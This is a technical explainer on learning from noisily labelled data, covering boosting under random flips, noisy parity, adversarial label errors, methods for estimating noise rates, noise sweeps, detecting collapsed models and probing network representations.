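In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) attribute the failure in this example to the linear model, although many researchers had concluded that convex losses cannot cope with noise. In the noisy data, each of the four positions has the label +1 with probability 90 percent, so the logistic loss is lowest when all four scores equal ln 9, or about 2.2. A weighted sum of the two coordinates cannot give the same score to (1, 0) and (0.01, −0.01) while also fitting the puller. A decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule can. Mansour and colleagues proved that their boosting algorithm, with the same kind of loss, learns the best rule on this data at any noise level below 50 percent when it builds such models, but can fail when it builds a linear one. Their analysis covers training on all possible inputs, so it does not address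 how well these models predict new ones.

The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes that neither the loss nor the algorithm is to blame. That goes too far, since changing the loss can also solve the problem for a linear model. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, has an average under random flips of

(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z.

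Noise only shrinks the slope, so the best weights stay the same as long as their total size is limited. On the four examples, those weights are proportional to 1 + 3γ and 3γ, which classifies all of them correctly. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives another easily separable dataset on which this loss reaches only 50 percent accuracy even without noise. Its resistance to noise there means only that noise doesn't lower the accuracy further. The loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

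Non-convex losses are another option because they can level off for badly misclassified examples, which limits the influence of a wrong label. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, which uses such a loss, withstood random flips. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) instead changed the structure of the classifier. They proved that their method reaches arbitrarily low error under random flips if the simple rules it combines are slightly better than ordinary boosting requires.

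This failure is mainly a risk for simpler models, such as a linear classifier trained on fixed features, because large networks can give similar scores to very different inputs.

### Parity learning with noise

In parity learning, each input is a string of bits, and its class depends on whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. With clean labels, each example gives a linear equation, and a computer can easily find the secret set by solving the equations by elimination. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the noisy version as the same problem, except that each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability below one half.

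 The labels still carry the answer, but no efficient way of extracting it is known.

With 1,000 positions and 10 percent noise, the earlier formula for the sample size gives about 8,700 labels for 99 percent confidence. The formula uses ε = 1/2 here because any wrong set of positions gives the wrong class on exactly half of all inputs. Finding the secret by checking every set against those labels would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks.

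Elimination would be faster, but it adds equations together, which also adds up their errors. The sum of two equations is wrong 18 percent of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 45 percent of the time, almost as often as a coin flip. One could instead pick 1,000 examples and solve them as if all their labels were right, but that would succeed only about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. Gradually improving a guess does not work either. A guess that has all but one of the right positions still agrees with the clean labels only half the time, so nothing indicates that it is close.

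The problem, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman studied in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, remains a standard example of a hard learning task. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* still based a hardness proof on the assumption that no polynomial-time method recovers the secret.

You can check whether a training method can use noisy labels by training on a small set with trusted labels, then flipping 10 percent of them at random and training again. The flips should reduce accuracy by roughly as much as the 1/M² rule predicts, provided that training stops before the model memorises them. If accuracy falls much more than that, the next step is to train a decision tree or another flexible model on the same flipped labels. A good result from that model suggests that the problem is the original model or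 its loss function. If every model does well on clean labels and badly on slightly noisy ones, the task may resemble parity, and correcting labels is likely to help more than changing the model.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

An adversary can put each error where it does the most harm. In the model of Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the adversary gets to replace each training example with probability η, and can substitute any input with any label. The adversary knows the right rule and the state of the learning algorithm. Unlike the adversary in the analysis by Diochnos, this one can concentrate the errors on a few inputs. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε on both classes unless

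η < ε/(1 + ε).

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a spam filter must learn whether prize announcements are spam and invoices are legitimate, or the other way round.

| Messages labelled "spam" | If prize announcements are spam | If invoices are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam | 90 genuine | 90 genuine |
| Prize announcements | 10 genuine | 10 from the adversary |
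| Invoices | 10 from the adversary | 10 genuine |

The filter receives the same 110 messages in both cases. The adversary manipulates the legitimate mail in the same way, so that mail doesn't help the filter tell the cases apart either. If the filter guesses the wrong case, it misses 10 percent of genuine spam and blocks 10 percent of legitimate mail. Treating both kinds of message as spam, or neither, still produces a 10 percent error on one side. The adversary needs only 10 of the 110 messages, or 9.1 percent, to cause this.

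In general, the adversary's share of the data, η, has to match the share made up of genuine disputed messages, (1 − η)ε. Solving η = (1 − η)ε gives η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary who controls a share η of the data can therefore force an error of at least η/(1 − η), however much data the learner has.

The limit is close to what a learner can achieve if computing time does not matter. Kearns and Li show that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements keeps the error below ε when η is less than ε/4, given enough data and a finite list of rules. Computationally efficient methods can do much worse. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt. The two are essentially equally hard for efficient methods that must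 cope with any distribution of inputs, but the second can be far harder when the distribution is fixed. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography usually assumes they exist. If they do, then for some tasks an efficient method can withstand the first adversary at a given noise rate, while no efficient method reaches even 51 percent accuracy against the second at a small fraction of that rate.

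Learners that see examples of only one class are especially vulnerable. For rules that require certain yes/no features to be present or absent, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner tolerates a malicious error rate of less than ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10 percent, the tolerated rate is less than 0.1 percent.

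Inspecting the training data alone cannot rule out an attack, because both situations in the spam example produce the same data. Someone trustworthy can show which situation is real by relabelling a sample that the suspected source could not have touched. It also helps to compare error rates between data suppliers and to look for identical inputs with conflicting labels. If each input has a single correct class, a conflict proves that at least one label is wrong, but the error may be an ordinary mistake.

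### Theoretical and practical limits

| Kind of noise | Theoretical limit | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, K classes | The right class stays ahead below (K − 1)/K | With early stopping, 86% accuracy on MNIST at 80% noise (Baygorrea and Gomes) |
| Pair-flip | The right class stays ahead below 50% | With MixUp on CIFAR-10, 78% accuracy at 40% noise and 12% at 60% (Oyen and colleagues) |
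| Concentrated in some regions | No safe average rate above zero; an ideal learner loses at most 2η | About 80% accuracy on MNIST at 20% noise (Drory and colleagues) |
| Random flips, linear model with a convex loss | The labels identify the class below 50%, but the method can fail at any rate above zero | Training error of 27 to 33% at 10% noise on a constructed task (Long and Servedio) |
| Random flips, parity | The labels identify the secret below 50% | No known polynomial-time method at a fixed noise rate |
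| Chosen by an adversary | Error of at least η/(1 − η) | Exhaustive search keeps the error to about 4η; efficient methods can do much worse (Kearns and Li; Blanc and colleagues) |

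## Measuring a dataset's noise, running a noise sweep and recognising collapse

Applying the limits worked out so far requires knowing how many of a dataset's labels are wrong and which classes the errors go to, so the first step is to measure both. A noise sweep then shows how a particular model's accuracy changes as more labels are wrong, and a few checks on the trained model show whether it has collapsed.

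### Relabelling a random sample

The most reliable way to estimate the noise rate is to draw examples at random and have a careful person label them again without seeing the given labels. Suppose 40 of 400 new labels disagree with the given ones. The estimate is 10 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 7.1 to 12.9 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate when errors are rare, runs from 7.4 to 13.3 percent. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 400 examples are about as informative for ten million labels as for ten thousand. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many examples.

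The same sample is much less informative about single classes. With ten balanced classes, it contains about 40 examples of each, and a class with 4 errors could have a true error rate anywhere from 4 to 23 percent. Drawing the same number of examples from each given label, then scaling up the counts, is a better way to estimate the transition matrix. The table does this for the uneven matrix of cats, dogs and foxes, with 1,000 animals of each class and 60 relabelled from each given label. For simplicity, each group of 60 has the same mix of true classes as all the animals with that label.

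| Given label | Animals with this label | True cats in the 60 | True dogs | True foxes | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1,200 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 20 animals |
| dog | 1,200 | 5 | 35 | 20 | 20 animals |
| fox | 600 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 animals |

After scaling, 100 foxes are labelled "cat", 400 "dog" and 500 "fox", so the fox row of the matrix is 0.10, 0.40, 0.50. Without scaling, the error rate for foxes would appear to be 33 percent instead of 50, because 25 of the 75 foxes in the sample have wrong labels.

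Relabellers make mistakes too, and these can make a dataset look noisier than it is. If 10 percent of the given labels and 5 percent of the new ones are wrong, independently and with ten classes, the two sets disagree on 14.4 percent of examples. Mistakes that both labellers make hide noise instead, because two people who both take a wolf for a dog will agree. A third person who settles the disagreements can correct the overestimate but won't find these shared mistakes.

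*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* compares two language models as labellers. The second, from a different family, saw only the message and the answer options, and it disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels, or 3.5 percent. This is only a rough guide to the noise rate, since either model could be wrong in each case. On 16 of the 33 disputed multiple-choice questions (48 percent), the second labeller chose the option that trained models most often confuse with the original label. Picking at random among the other options would have matched 27 percent of the time, so the errors look somewhat more class-dependent than uniform, although 33 cases are few.

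### Estimating the noise from a model's predictions

Relabelling 60 examples per label takes a lot of work when there are hundreds of classes, but a trained model can provide an estimate instead. The usual method relies on anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as inputs that belong to one class with a probability of one or close to it. If a photograph certainly shows a cat, a model that has learned the given labels well should predict "dog" with the same probability that cats have of being labelled "dog". Its output for that photograph is therefore the cat row of the transition matrix. Nobody knows which photographs are anchor points, so the method picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability of "cat". One badly estimated probability can then make the whole row wrong.

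The method in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, from September 2026, replaces the single photograph with a group. It splits the data in two and uses one half to train a classifier that picks out inputs with the given label "cat". In the other half, it collects the inputs that this classifier ranks highest and counts how often each label occurs among them. If the choice of the group does not depend on the labels counted, then with probability 1 − δ no entry in the row is off by more than

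(2/g)(r + e) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m),

where m is the number of inputs in the group. The gap g is the probability that a cat is labelled "cat" minus the highest probability that an animal of any other class is. The group must have a certain minimum size, and r is the smallest share of other animals that any group of that size could contain. The last quantity, e, measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one.

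With ten classes and 40 percent uniform noise, g is 0.56. If even the best group contains 2 percent other animals, the first part of the bound is 7.2 percentage points. The second part is 10.3 points for a group of 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, and it shrinks as the group grows. Both parts are worst-case figures. The paper's two practical algorithms choose the group's size using the same labels they count, which weakens their guarantees. In tests on MNIST and a dataset of letters, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the single-photograph method's error levelled off. The new method needs separate classifiers for every class and may struggle with rare classes.

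All of this assumes that the noise depends only on the true class. If it also depends on the input, noisy data alone cannot determine the transition matrix without further assumptions, as *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* points out. Knowing whether the noise is uniform would help, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) offers a test that uses anchor points to look for evidence against uniform noise. A dataset that passes may still have slightly uneven noise.

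### Why noise can look like class overlap

Some label noise cannot be detected from the inputs and given labels alone. Suppose 60 percent of a set of blurred photographs show dogs and 40 percent show foxes, and an annotator who cannot tell them apart guesses in the same proportions. The annotator mislabels 48 percent of the photographs, but the labelled set has the same statistics as it would with perfect labels.

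*Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) simulates harmless label noise with 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped classes. It draws each point's given label at random according to the probability of each class at that point. In total, 24 percent of the given labels were wrong, but they had the same joint distribution with the inputs as the true labels did. Training on them therefore works as well on average as training on the true labels. As a result, a relabelled sample can show a high noise rate in a dataset that would still train a good model.

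*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives two conditions under which the true classes can be recovered in a two-class task. Most of the given labels must be correct, and the classes must be "mutually irreducible", meaning roughly that neither class is a blend that contains some of the other. Every noisy dataset is consistent with exactly one pair of classes that meets these conditions, and it is the pair obtained by removing as much noise as possible. If the real classes overlap more than the conditions allow, a noise estimate that relies on the conditions counts some of that overlap as noise.

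A weak model inflates the estimate further. On a balanced five-class dataset, a model that has learned nothing disagrees with about 80 percent of the labels even if every label is right. A high noise estimate from a model that scores close to chance is therefore not evidence that the labels are bad.

### Error rates in well-known datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller combined the two approaches in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each dataset, they estimated the number of wrong labels using predictions from a model that had not trained on the labels being checked, then picked that many of the most suspicious examples. They showed each of these examples to five crowd workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they used a random sample of them. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

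| Dataset | Labels the model marked as wrong | Labels that workers confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2.8% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 22.4% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10.9% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 13.5% | 10.12% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.2% | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 5.3% | 3.90% |

Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed on average 51 percent of the label errors that the model had flagged, and the confirmed error rate averaged 3.3 percent. For CIFAR-100, the model's estimate was almost four times as high as the confirmed rate. The confirmed rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the model had not flagged.

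The confirmed errors also include some that are not wrong labels as defined here. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, 1,428 (2.9 percent of the dataset) had one clearly better label. In another 597, the workers saw both the given class and the model's suggestion in the picture. For the rest, the workers chose neither class or could not agree.

New human labels can be much less accurate than a benchmark's original labels. The three human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier all use labels from the same crowd workers, three per image. The version with 9 percent noise takes the majority vote, the 17 percent version uses one worker's label, and the 40 percent version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. Collecting several labels per example and taking the majority vote can therefore roughly halve the noise rate. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, which introduced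 these labels, shows that the errors depend on the individual image, so a transition matrix describes them only approximately.

### Setting up a noise sweep

A sweep should start from labels that someone has checked, because existing noise adds to the noise the experimenter puts in. If 10 percent of two-class labels are wrong at the start and the experimenter flips 20 percent at random, 26 percent are wrong afterwards.

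The test set's labels should be checked too, and a model's predictions should not decide which examples stay in it. Suppose an experimenter drops every example whose label differs from a simple word-count classifier's prediction, then splits the remaining data into training and test sets. The test set then lacks the examples that this classifier gets wrong. The classifier's score rises even if every dropped label was right, and it may seem to beat a better model.

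Uniform noise is the least harmful kind, so a sweep that uses only uniform noise can miss a collapse that a dataset's real errors would cause. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the word-count classifier with 40 percent of its labels wrong lost 35.1 points when every wrong label was the class most likely to be confused with the true one, against 19.5 under uniform noise. A sensible design runs uniform noise as a reference and noise that follows the measured transition matrix as the realistic case.

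Accuracy also depends on which examples are mislabelled. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40 percent of the labels on a set of positive and negative reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Accuracy was 82.3 percent when the flipped examples were chosen at random, but 75.5 percent when they were the ones with the most influence on the model.

The noise rates should extend past the calculated threshold and lie closer together near it. In *The Effects of Label Errors in Training Data on Model Performance*, Pellegrino, Zhao and Fieguth trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with noise rates from 0 to 100 percent, using uniform noise in which every changed label was wrong. Accuracy stayed above 95 percent until close to 90 percent noise and then fell almost to zero, so a sweep that stopped at 80 percent would have missed the collapse.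 The drop came at about 83 percent with only six of the digits and at 50 percent with two, matching (K − 1)/K for K classes in each case.

Pellegrino and colleagues trained for 12 epochs, which probably left little time for memorisation. Baygorrea and Gomes trained an MNIST network for 200 epochs, and with 80 percent noise it ended at only 20 percent accuracy. A sweep should therefore report accuracy at both the best and the final epoch. Reporting only the best epoch hides the damage from memorisation, while reporting only the final epoch can make that damage look like a threshold. The best epoch should be chosen using a clean validation set, separate from the test set.

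Repeated runs are essential near the noise level where learning collapses. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* repeated one setting, Llama-2 (a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters) with 40 percent of labels flipped, using three more random seeds. The runs scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. Their average, 68.8 percent, is not close to any of the three scores, so it is better to report every run. If a quarter of all runs collapse, a test with five seeds will show no collapse about 24 percent of the time, and a test with ten seeds about 6 percent of the time.

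A sweep report should also state whether the total number of labels stays fixed or, as in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, the number of clean ones, because the same noise rate can cause a collapse in one design but not in the other. The effect of a given noise rate also depends on the size of the dataset. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, making 20 percent of labels wrong at random lowered the language model's score by 3.4 points with all 2,818 rows and by 5.6 points with half of them.

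The learning rate needs tuning at each noise level, because the instability described earlier can look like a collapse caused by the labels. Tuning on the test set can make a collapsed model appear to have learned. A collapsed two-class model scores 50 percent on average, but the best of 20 such models will score about 57 percent on 200 test examples by luck, if each one guesses independently.

When a sweep includes smaller clean datasets for comparison, training length also needs controlling, because fewer rows mean fewer training steps per epoch. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* tested the effect of training length on 564 clean rows by raising the number of steps from 32 to 160. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, less than the 2.3-point difference between two ordinary runs, so the number of rows probably mattered more than the number of steps.

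### Loss as an early warning

Under uniform noise, accuracy can stay high right up to the threshold, which gives no warning that it is near. The loss rises steadily. An ideal model gives the true class a probability of 1 − η and each other class η/(K − 1). Its loss on a clean test set is therefore −ln(1 − η), and its loss on the noisy training labels is

−(1 − η) ln(1 − η) − η ln(η/(K − 1)).

| Noise rate (10 classes, uniform) | Ideal accuracy, clean test | Ideal loss, clean test | Ideal loss, noisy training labels |
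|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.61 | 2.26 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 95% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.29 |

At the threshold, every class has a probability of 10 percent, and both losses equal ln 10, or 2.30. Pellegrino and colleagues found that the two losses crossed at about the predicted noise rate and loss value. Below the threshold the test loss was lower than the training loss, and above it the test loss rose sharply while the training loss levelled off. The comparison works only for a model that has not memorised its labels, because memorisation pushes the training loss toward zero at any noise rate.

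Confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own answer, falls for the same reason. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the average confidence of models trained on clean labels was 6.6 points above their accuracy. With 20 percent uniform noise, confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy. With 40 percent, it was about 54 percent, which was 24.3 points below accuracy. The part of the data that the training program used to adjust the model's probabilities also contained wrong labels, which may explain some of the drop.

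### Published sweeps for comparison

A new sweep is easier to interpret alongside published sweeps with a similar number of classes and amount of data. The table gives clean accuracy for text models. The review task has two classes, 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The message task is the multiple-choice one from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*.

| Model and task | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
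|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters), reviews | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, reviews | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| Pre-trained language model, messages, uniform noise | 86.9% | 83.5% | – | 78.1% |
| Word-count classifier, messages, uniform noise | 85.9% | 79.1% | – | 66.4% |
| Word-count classifier, messages, errors to the likeliest confusion | 85.9% | 75.8% | – | 50.8% |

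By the rule derived earlier, the 10,000 review labels are equivalent to about 3,600 clean ones at 20 percent noise and 400 at 40 percent, so we should expect roughly what the models show, small losses at 20 percent and large ones at 40 percent. Qwen2 is larger than GPT-2 but lost far more accuracy, so larger models were not always more robust to noise. Most entries are single runs, and Llama-2's higher score at 30 percent noise than at 20 percent is almost certainly due to chance.

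One Llama-2 seed scored 95.7 percent and another 27.2 percent at the same noise rate. The lower-scoring run probably failed because of a problem in training. The noise was below the 50 percent threshold for random flips, and the higher score shows that the labels still identified the right class. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* instead attributes the spread between seeds to a critical threshold near 40 percent noise.

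That score is also hard to interpret because the models write their answers as text, and the paper counts an answer as correct only if it matches the right label. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 0.12 percent on this two-class task and Llama-2 scored 1.13 percent, presumably because they usually wrote something other than a label. A score of 27.2 percent could therefore mean that the model gave the opposite label for most reviews, which would be inversion, or that it often gave neither label. Counting right labels, wrong labels and other text separately would show which happened.

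A dataset with real label errors gives a classifier's accuracy at only one noise level, because researchers can't directly adjust the amount of human or web noise. If examples have both an original and a corrected label, researchers can run a sweep by starting with the corrected labels and restoring the original wrong ones a tenth at a time. This keeps the errors on the inputs that people actually mislabelled.

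Studies of text suggest that real errors do more harm than artificial ones at the same rate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, a language model, withstood artificial label noise but did much worse under realistic errors that depended on the text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* cites similar results for finding names in text, with errors by experts, crowd workers and language models. The evidence from images is more mixed, since even the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10 change the most common label for very few images, by the estimate mentioned earlier. An artificial sweep is therefore a rough guide to real noise, and could overstate or understate the harm.

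### Recognising a collapsed model

Accuracy alone, whether low or high, does not show whether a model has collapsed. Four measurements of the same model are usually enough to tell: its clean accuracy, its accuracy on the given training labels, the mix of classes it predicts, and its accuracy on each true class.

| State of the model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on given training labels | Predictions on new inputs |
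|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the task and ignored the wrong labels | High | About 1 − η | All classes, in roughly the true proportions |
| Memorised, but still useful | Between chance and its earlier best | Near 100% | All classes, with errors in every class |
| Collapsed to one answer | The share of that class | The share of that given label | One class |
| Collapsed after memorising | About 1/K with balanced classes | Near 100% | Many classes, unrelated to the true one |
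| Inverted | Below chance | Above chance | Many classes, but rarely the true one |

Clean accuracy should be compared with two baselines, the score from guessing uniformly and the score from always predicting the most common class. The comparison has to allow for test set size. On 1,000 balanced two-class examples, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a model that scores 52 percent may well have learned nothing. With ten classes the standard error is 0.9 points, so 13 percent would be good evidence of some learning.

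Counting how often the model predicts each class takes a few seconds and reveals the most common failure, in which the model predicts the same class for every input. It can also reveal that a model has stopped predicting one class while its overall accuracy is still 90 percent, as in the earlier example with ten classes.

Retraining the model with a different seed shows how much of its behaviour is stable. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, two clean models gave different answers on an average of 9.5 percent of the test questions, although all the clean models had nearly identical accuracy. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on nearly a quarter of the questions. Two collapsed models that spread their answers evenly over ten classes, regardless of the input, agree only 10 percent of the time.

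Two models can agree closely even when training has failed. They agree completely if both always predict the same class or both have learned the same pair-flip errors. Models trained on the same labels may also agree because they memorised the same wrong labels, but training each model on a different half of the data rules this out.

The most informative control is a model trained on shuffled labels. The experimenter randomly reassigns the given labels among the inputs and repeats the whole procedure, including the tuning. Shuffling keeps the number of labels in each class but destroys their connection with the inputs, so the control's score shows what the procedure achieves when there is nothing to learn. This is a better baseline than 1/K because it includes the effects of unbalanced classes and of picking the best epoch. If the real labels had no connection with the inputs, the real model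 would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 shuffled controls. A single control is still useful if the gap is large.

### A collapse that scores 96 percent

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 are spam. Users have reported only 400 of the spam messages, and the other 600 are labelled "legitimate". Only 6 percent of all labels are wrong, but 60 percent of spam has the wrong label. This puts the spam class past its threshold, so an ideal learner calls every message legitimate.

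The table compares this constant filter with a useful one that catches 70 percent of spam and wrongly blocks 60 of every 900 legitimate messages. The test set has 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, and its given labels contain the same kind of error as the training labels.

| Measurement | Constant filter | Useful filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on given test labels | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on true test labels | 90.0% | 91.0% |
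| Accuracy on legitimate messages | 100% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy on spam | 0% | 70% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 81.7% |
| Messages it calls spam | 0 | 130 |

Someone who saw only the given test labels would choose the constant filter, which calls every email legitimate. With corrected test labels, the useful filter leads by one point, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 emails. The accuracy on each class shows that the constant filter is worthless, as does the fact that it called no messages spam. A control trained on shuffled labels would also call everything legitimate and score the same 96 and 90 percent.

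The constant filter may still have learned to tell the two kinds of message apart, like the model in the earlier example that called every animal a dog. It predicts the same class for every message, so we have to look at its probabilities or the representation behind them to find out.

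## Checking what the network's representation still contains

The spam filter that classifies every message as legitimate may still compute quite different internal values for spam and legitimate mail. A network's last layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so fitting it to wrong labels can produce wrong answers from a good representation. Suppose 60 percent of dogs are labeled "fox" and 60 percent of foxes are labeled "dog". An ideal learner trained on these labels would classify every dog as a fox and every fox as a dog, which requires telling them apart. Swapping the last layer's weights for the two classes would correct every answer.

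### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a new last layer trained on a network's existing hidden numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the network, pass some correctly labelled examples through it, and record the numbers from one hidden layer.
2. Train a new last layer to predict the correct labels from those numbers.
3. Measure its accuracy on other correctly labelled examples.
4. Do the same with an untrained copy of the network, which still has its random starting weights.

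The third step needs separate examples because a probe on a layer of 512 numbers can fit almost any labels on 100 examples, right or wrong.

The untrained copy matters because random weights already produce useful features, so a good probe score alone does not show that the network learned anything in training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tested networks before the first training step. The networks scored at chance, but probes on their hidden layers scored well above it. In some early layers of ResNet-18 at high noise rates, the probe on the untrained network beat the best accuracy the model reached during training.

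The benefit of training also varies with the architecture. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests several networks on finding the largest number attached to any node of a graph. For one architecture, training on clean labels cut the probe's relative error from 0.79 to 0.01. For another, the error was already 0.00005 before training and fell only to 0.00001.

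The labels for the probe should be clean. Ketha and Ramaswamy also fitted ordinary probes to the noisy training labels, and in most of their networks, the probe on at least one layer lost accuracy along with the model. They suggest that a probe trained to minimise its loss on wrong labels learns to reproduce them.

### Accuracy of 0.2 percent with a good representation

Li, Zhang and colleagues used probes to measure how well a network withstands label noise. In one experiment they changed 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100 to the next class, far above the 50 percent threshold for pair-flip noise. They trained three networks with DivideMix, a method that treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled, and then trained probes using correct labels for a tenth of the images.

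| Network | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | 0.2% | 76.1% |
| 9-layer convolutional | 0.3% | 68.8% |
| 4-layer fully connected | 1.3% | 11.9% |

The residual network almost never gave the right class, yet its representation supported nearly the same accuracy as training on clean labels (77.1 percent). By the earlier formula for pair-flip noise, each of these labels still carries 5.9 of the 6.6 bits in a correct one. To learn to answer with the next class, a network must first recognise the true class. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. If the true class and the wrong label depend on the same features, and the network learns those features well from clean data, it also learns them from noisy data.

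The probe needs few labels when the representation is good. On CIFAR-10, with 80 percent of labels flipped between similar classes, DivideMix reached 56.2 percent accuracy. A probe trained on ten correct labels per class reached 88.7 percent, and one trained on 500 per class reached 93.9 percent.

The fully connected network's low probe score is harder to interpret. With 20 percent of the labels moved, the model scored 31.5 percent and its probe scored 11.1 percent, so the probe missed information that the model was using. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can extract, and it is worth probing several layers before concluding that a representation is poor.

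Wrong labels can also make a network lose useful features. The same researchers painted a pink spot on each CIFAR-10 image and made the spot's position the true class. The wrong labels named the object in the picture. When 75 percent of the labels named the object, the convolutional network's probe scored 15 percent, against 10 for guessing, while the fully connected network's probe scored 100. Convolutional networks are good at recognising objects, so this one learned the wrong labels and stopped representing the spot. The fully connected network's perfect score may be partly due to its design, because its layers respond to exact pixel positions even with random weights. The paper gives no untrained baseline for these images to compare with.

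### Networks that memorise but keep useful layers

Uniform noise is a harder test because each label carries much less information. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, randomly redrew 20 to 100 percent of the labels in several image datasets and trained networks until they fitted nearly all the labels or reached 500 epochs.

The probe uses no clean labels. For each class, it collects the hidden outputs of all training examples given that label and finds the main directions in which those outputs lie. It then assigns a new input to the class whose directions best fit its hidden output. With 80 percent of the labels redrawn at random (72 percent wrong), a fully connected network scored 34 percent on MNIST, while the probe scored over 80 percent on its later layers. A convolutional network scored 25 percent on Fashion-MNIST, while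 the probe scored about 75 percent on one of its layers.

The probe can do this because it averages over thousands of labels, as a network does early in training, and the correct label is still the most common one in each class. It appears on 28 percent of the class's examples, while each wrong label appears on 8 percent.

Across eight combinations of network and dataset and four noise rates, the probe beat the model in 31 of 32 cases. The researchers chose the layer with the highest test accuracy in each case, which slightly inflates the probe's results. Stopping training early would often have worked as well as the probe. On MNIST, the model at its best epoch scored over 90 percent at every noise rate up to 80 percent of labels redrawn, and the probe on the last hidden layer came close to that but did not match it. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better than early stopping when less than 60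 percent of the labels were redrawn.

The 2026 paper tracks the same kinds of network through training. In most of them, the probe's accuracy peaks early, as the model's does, but on the best layers it then falls less than the model's and levels off.

Ketha and Ramaswamy then showed that the last layer could have used this information. They computed one direction per class from the hidden outputs and the noisy labels, and replaced the last layer's weights with these directions. In most networks, this raised accuracy to match the probe's without further training. ResNet-18 was the exception, and at lower noise rates the edit reduced its accuracy. Its most useful features were in the early layers, which a new last layer cannot use directly.

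### Comparing representations without labels

A probe measures a representation by one task. Umar and colleagues used a measure that needs no labels, called information imbalance. Take two representations, A and B, of the same N images. For each image, find its nearest neighbour in A, then rank that neighbour by closeness in B, with 0 for the closest. The imbalance from A to B is

2/N × the average of those ranks.

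If A's neighbours are also neighbours in B, the result is close to 0. If the representations are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1.

The imbalance depends on direction. Suppose A is the positions of cities on a map and B is only their latitudes. Cities close together on the map have similar latitudes, so the imbalance from A to B is low. Cities with the same latitude may be on different continents, so the imbalance from B to A is high. This asymmetry means that A contains more information than B.

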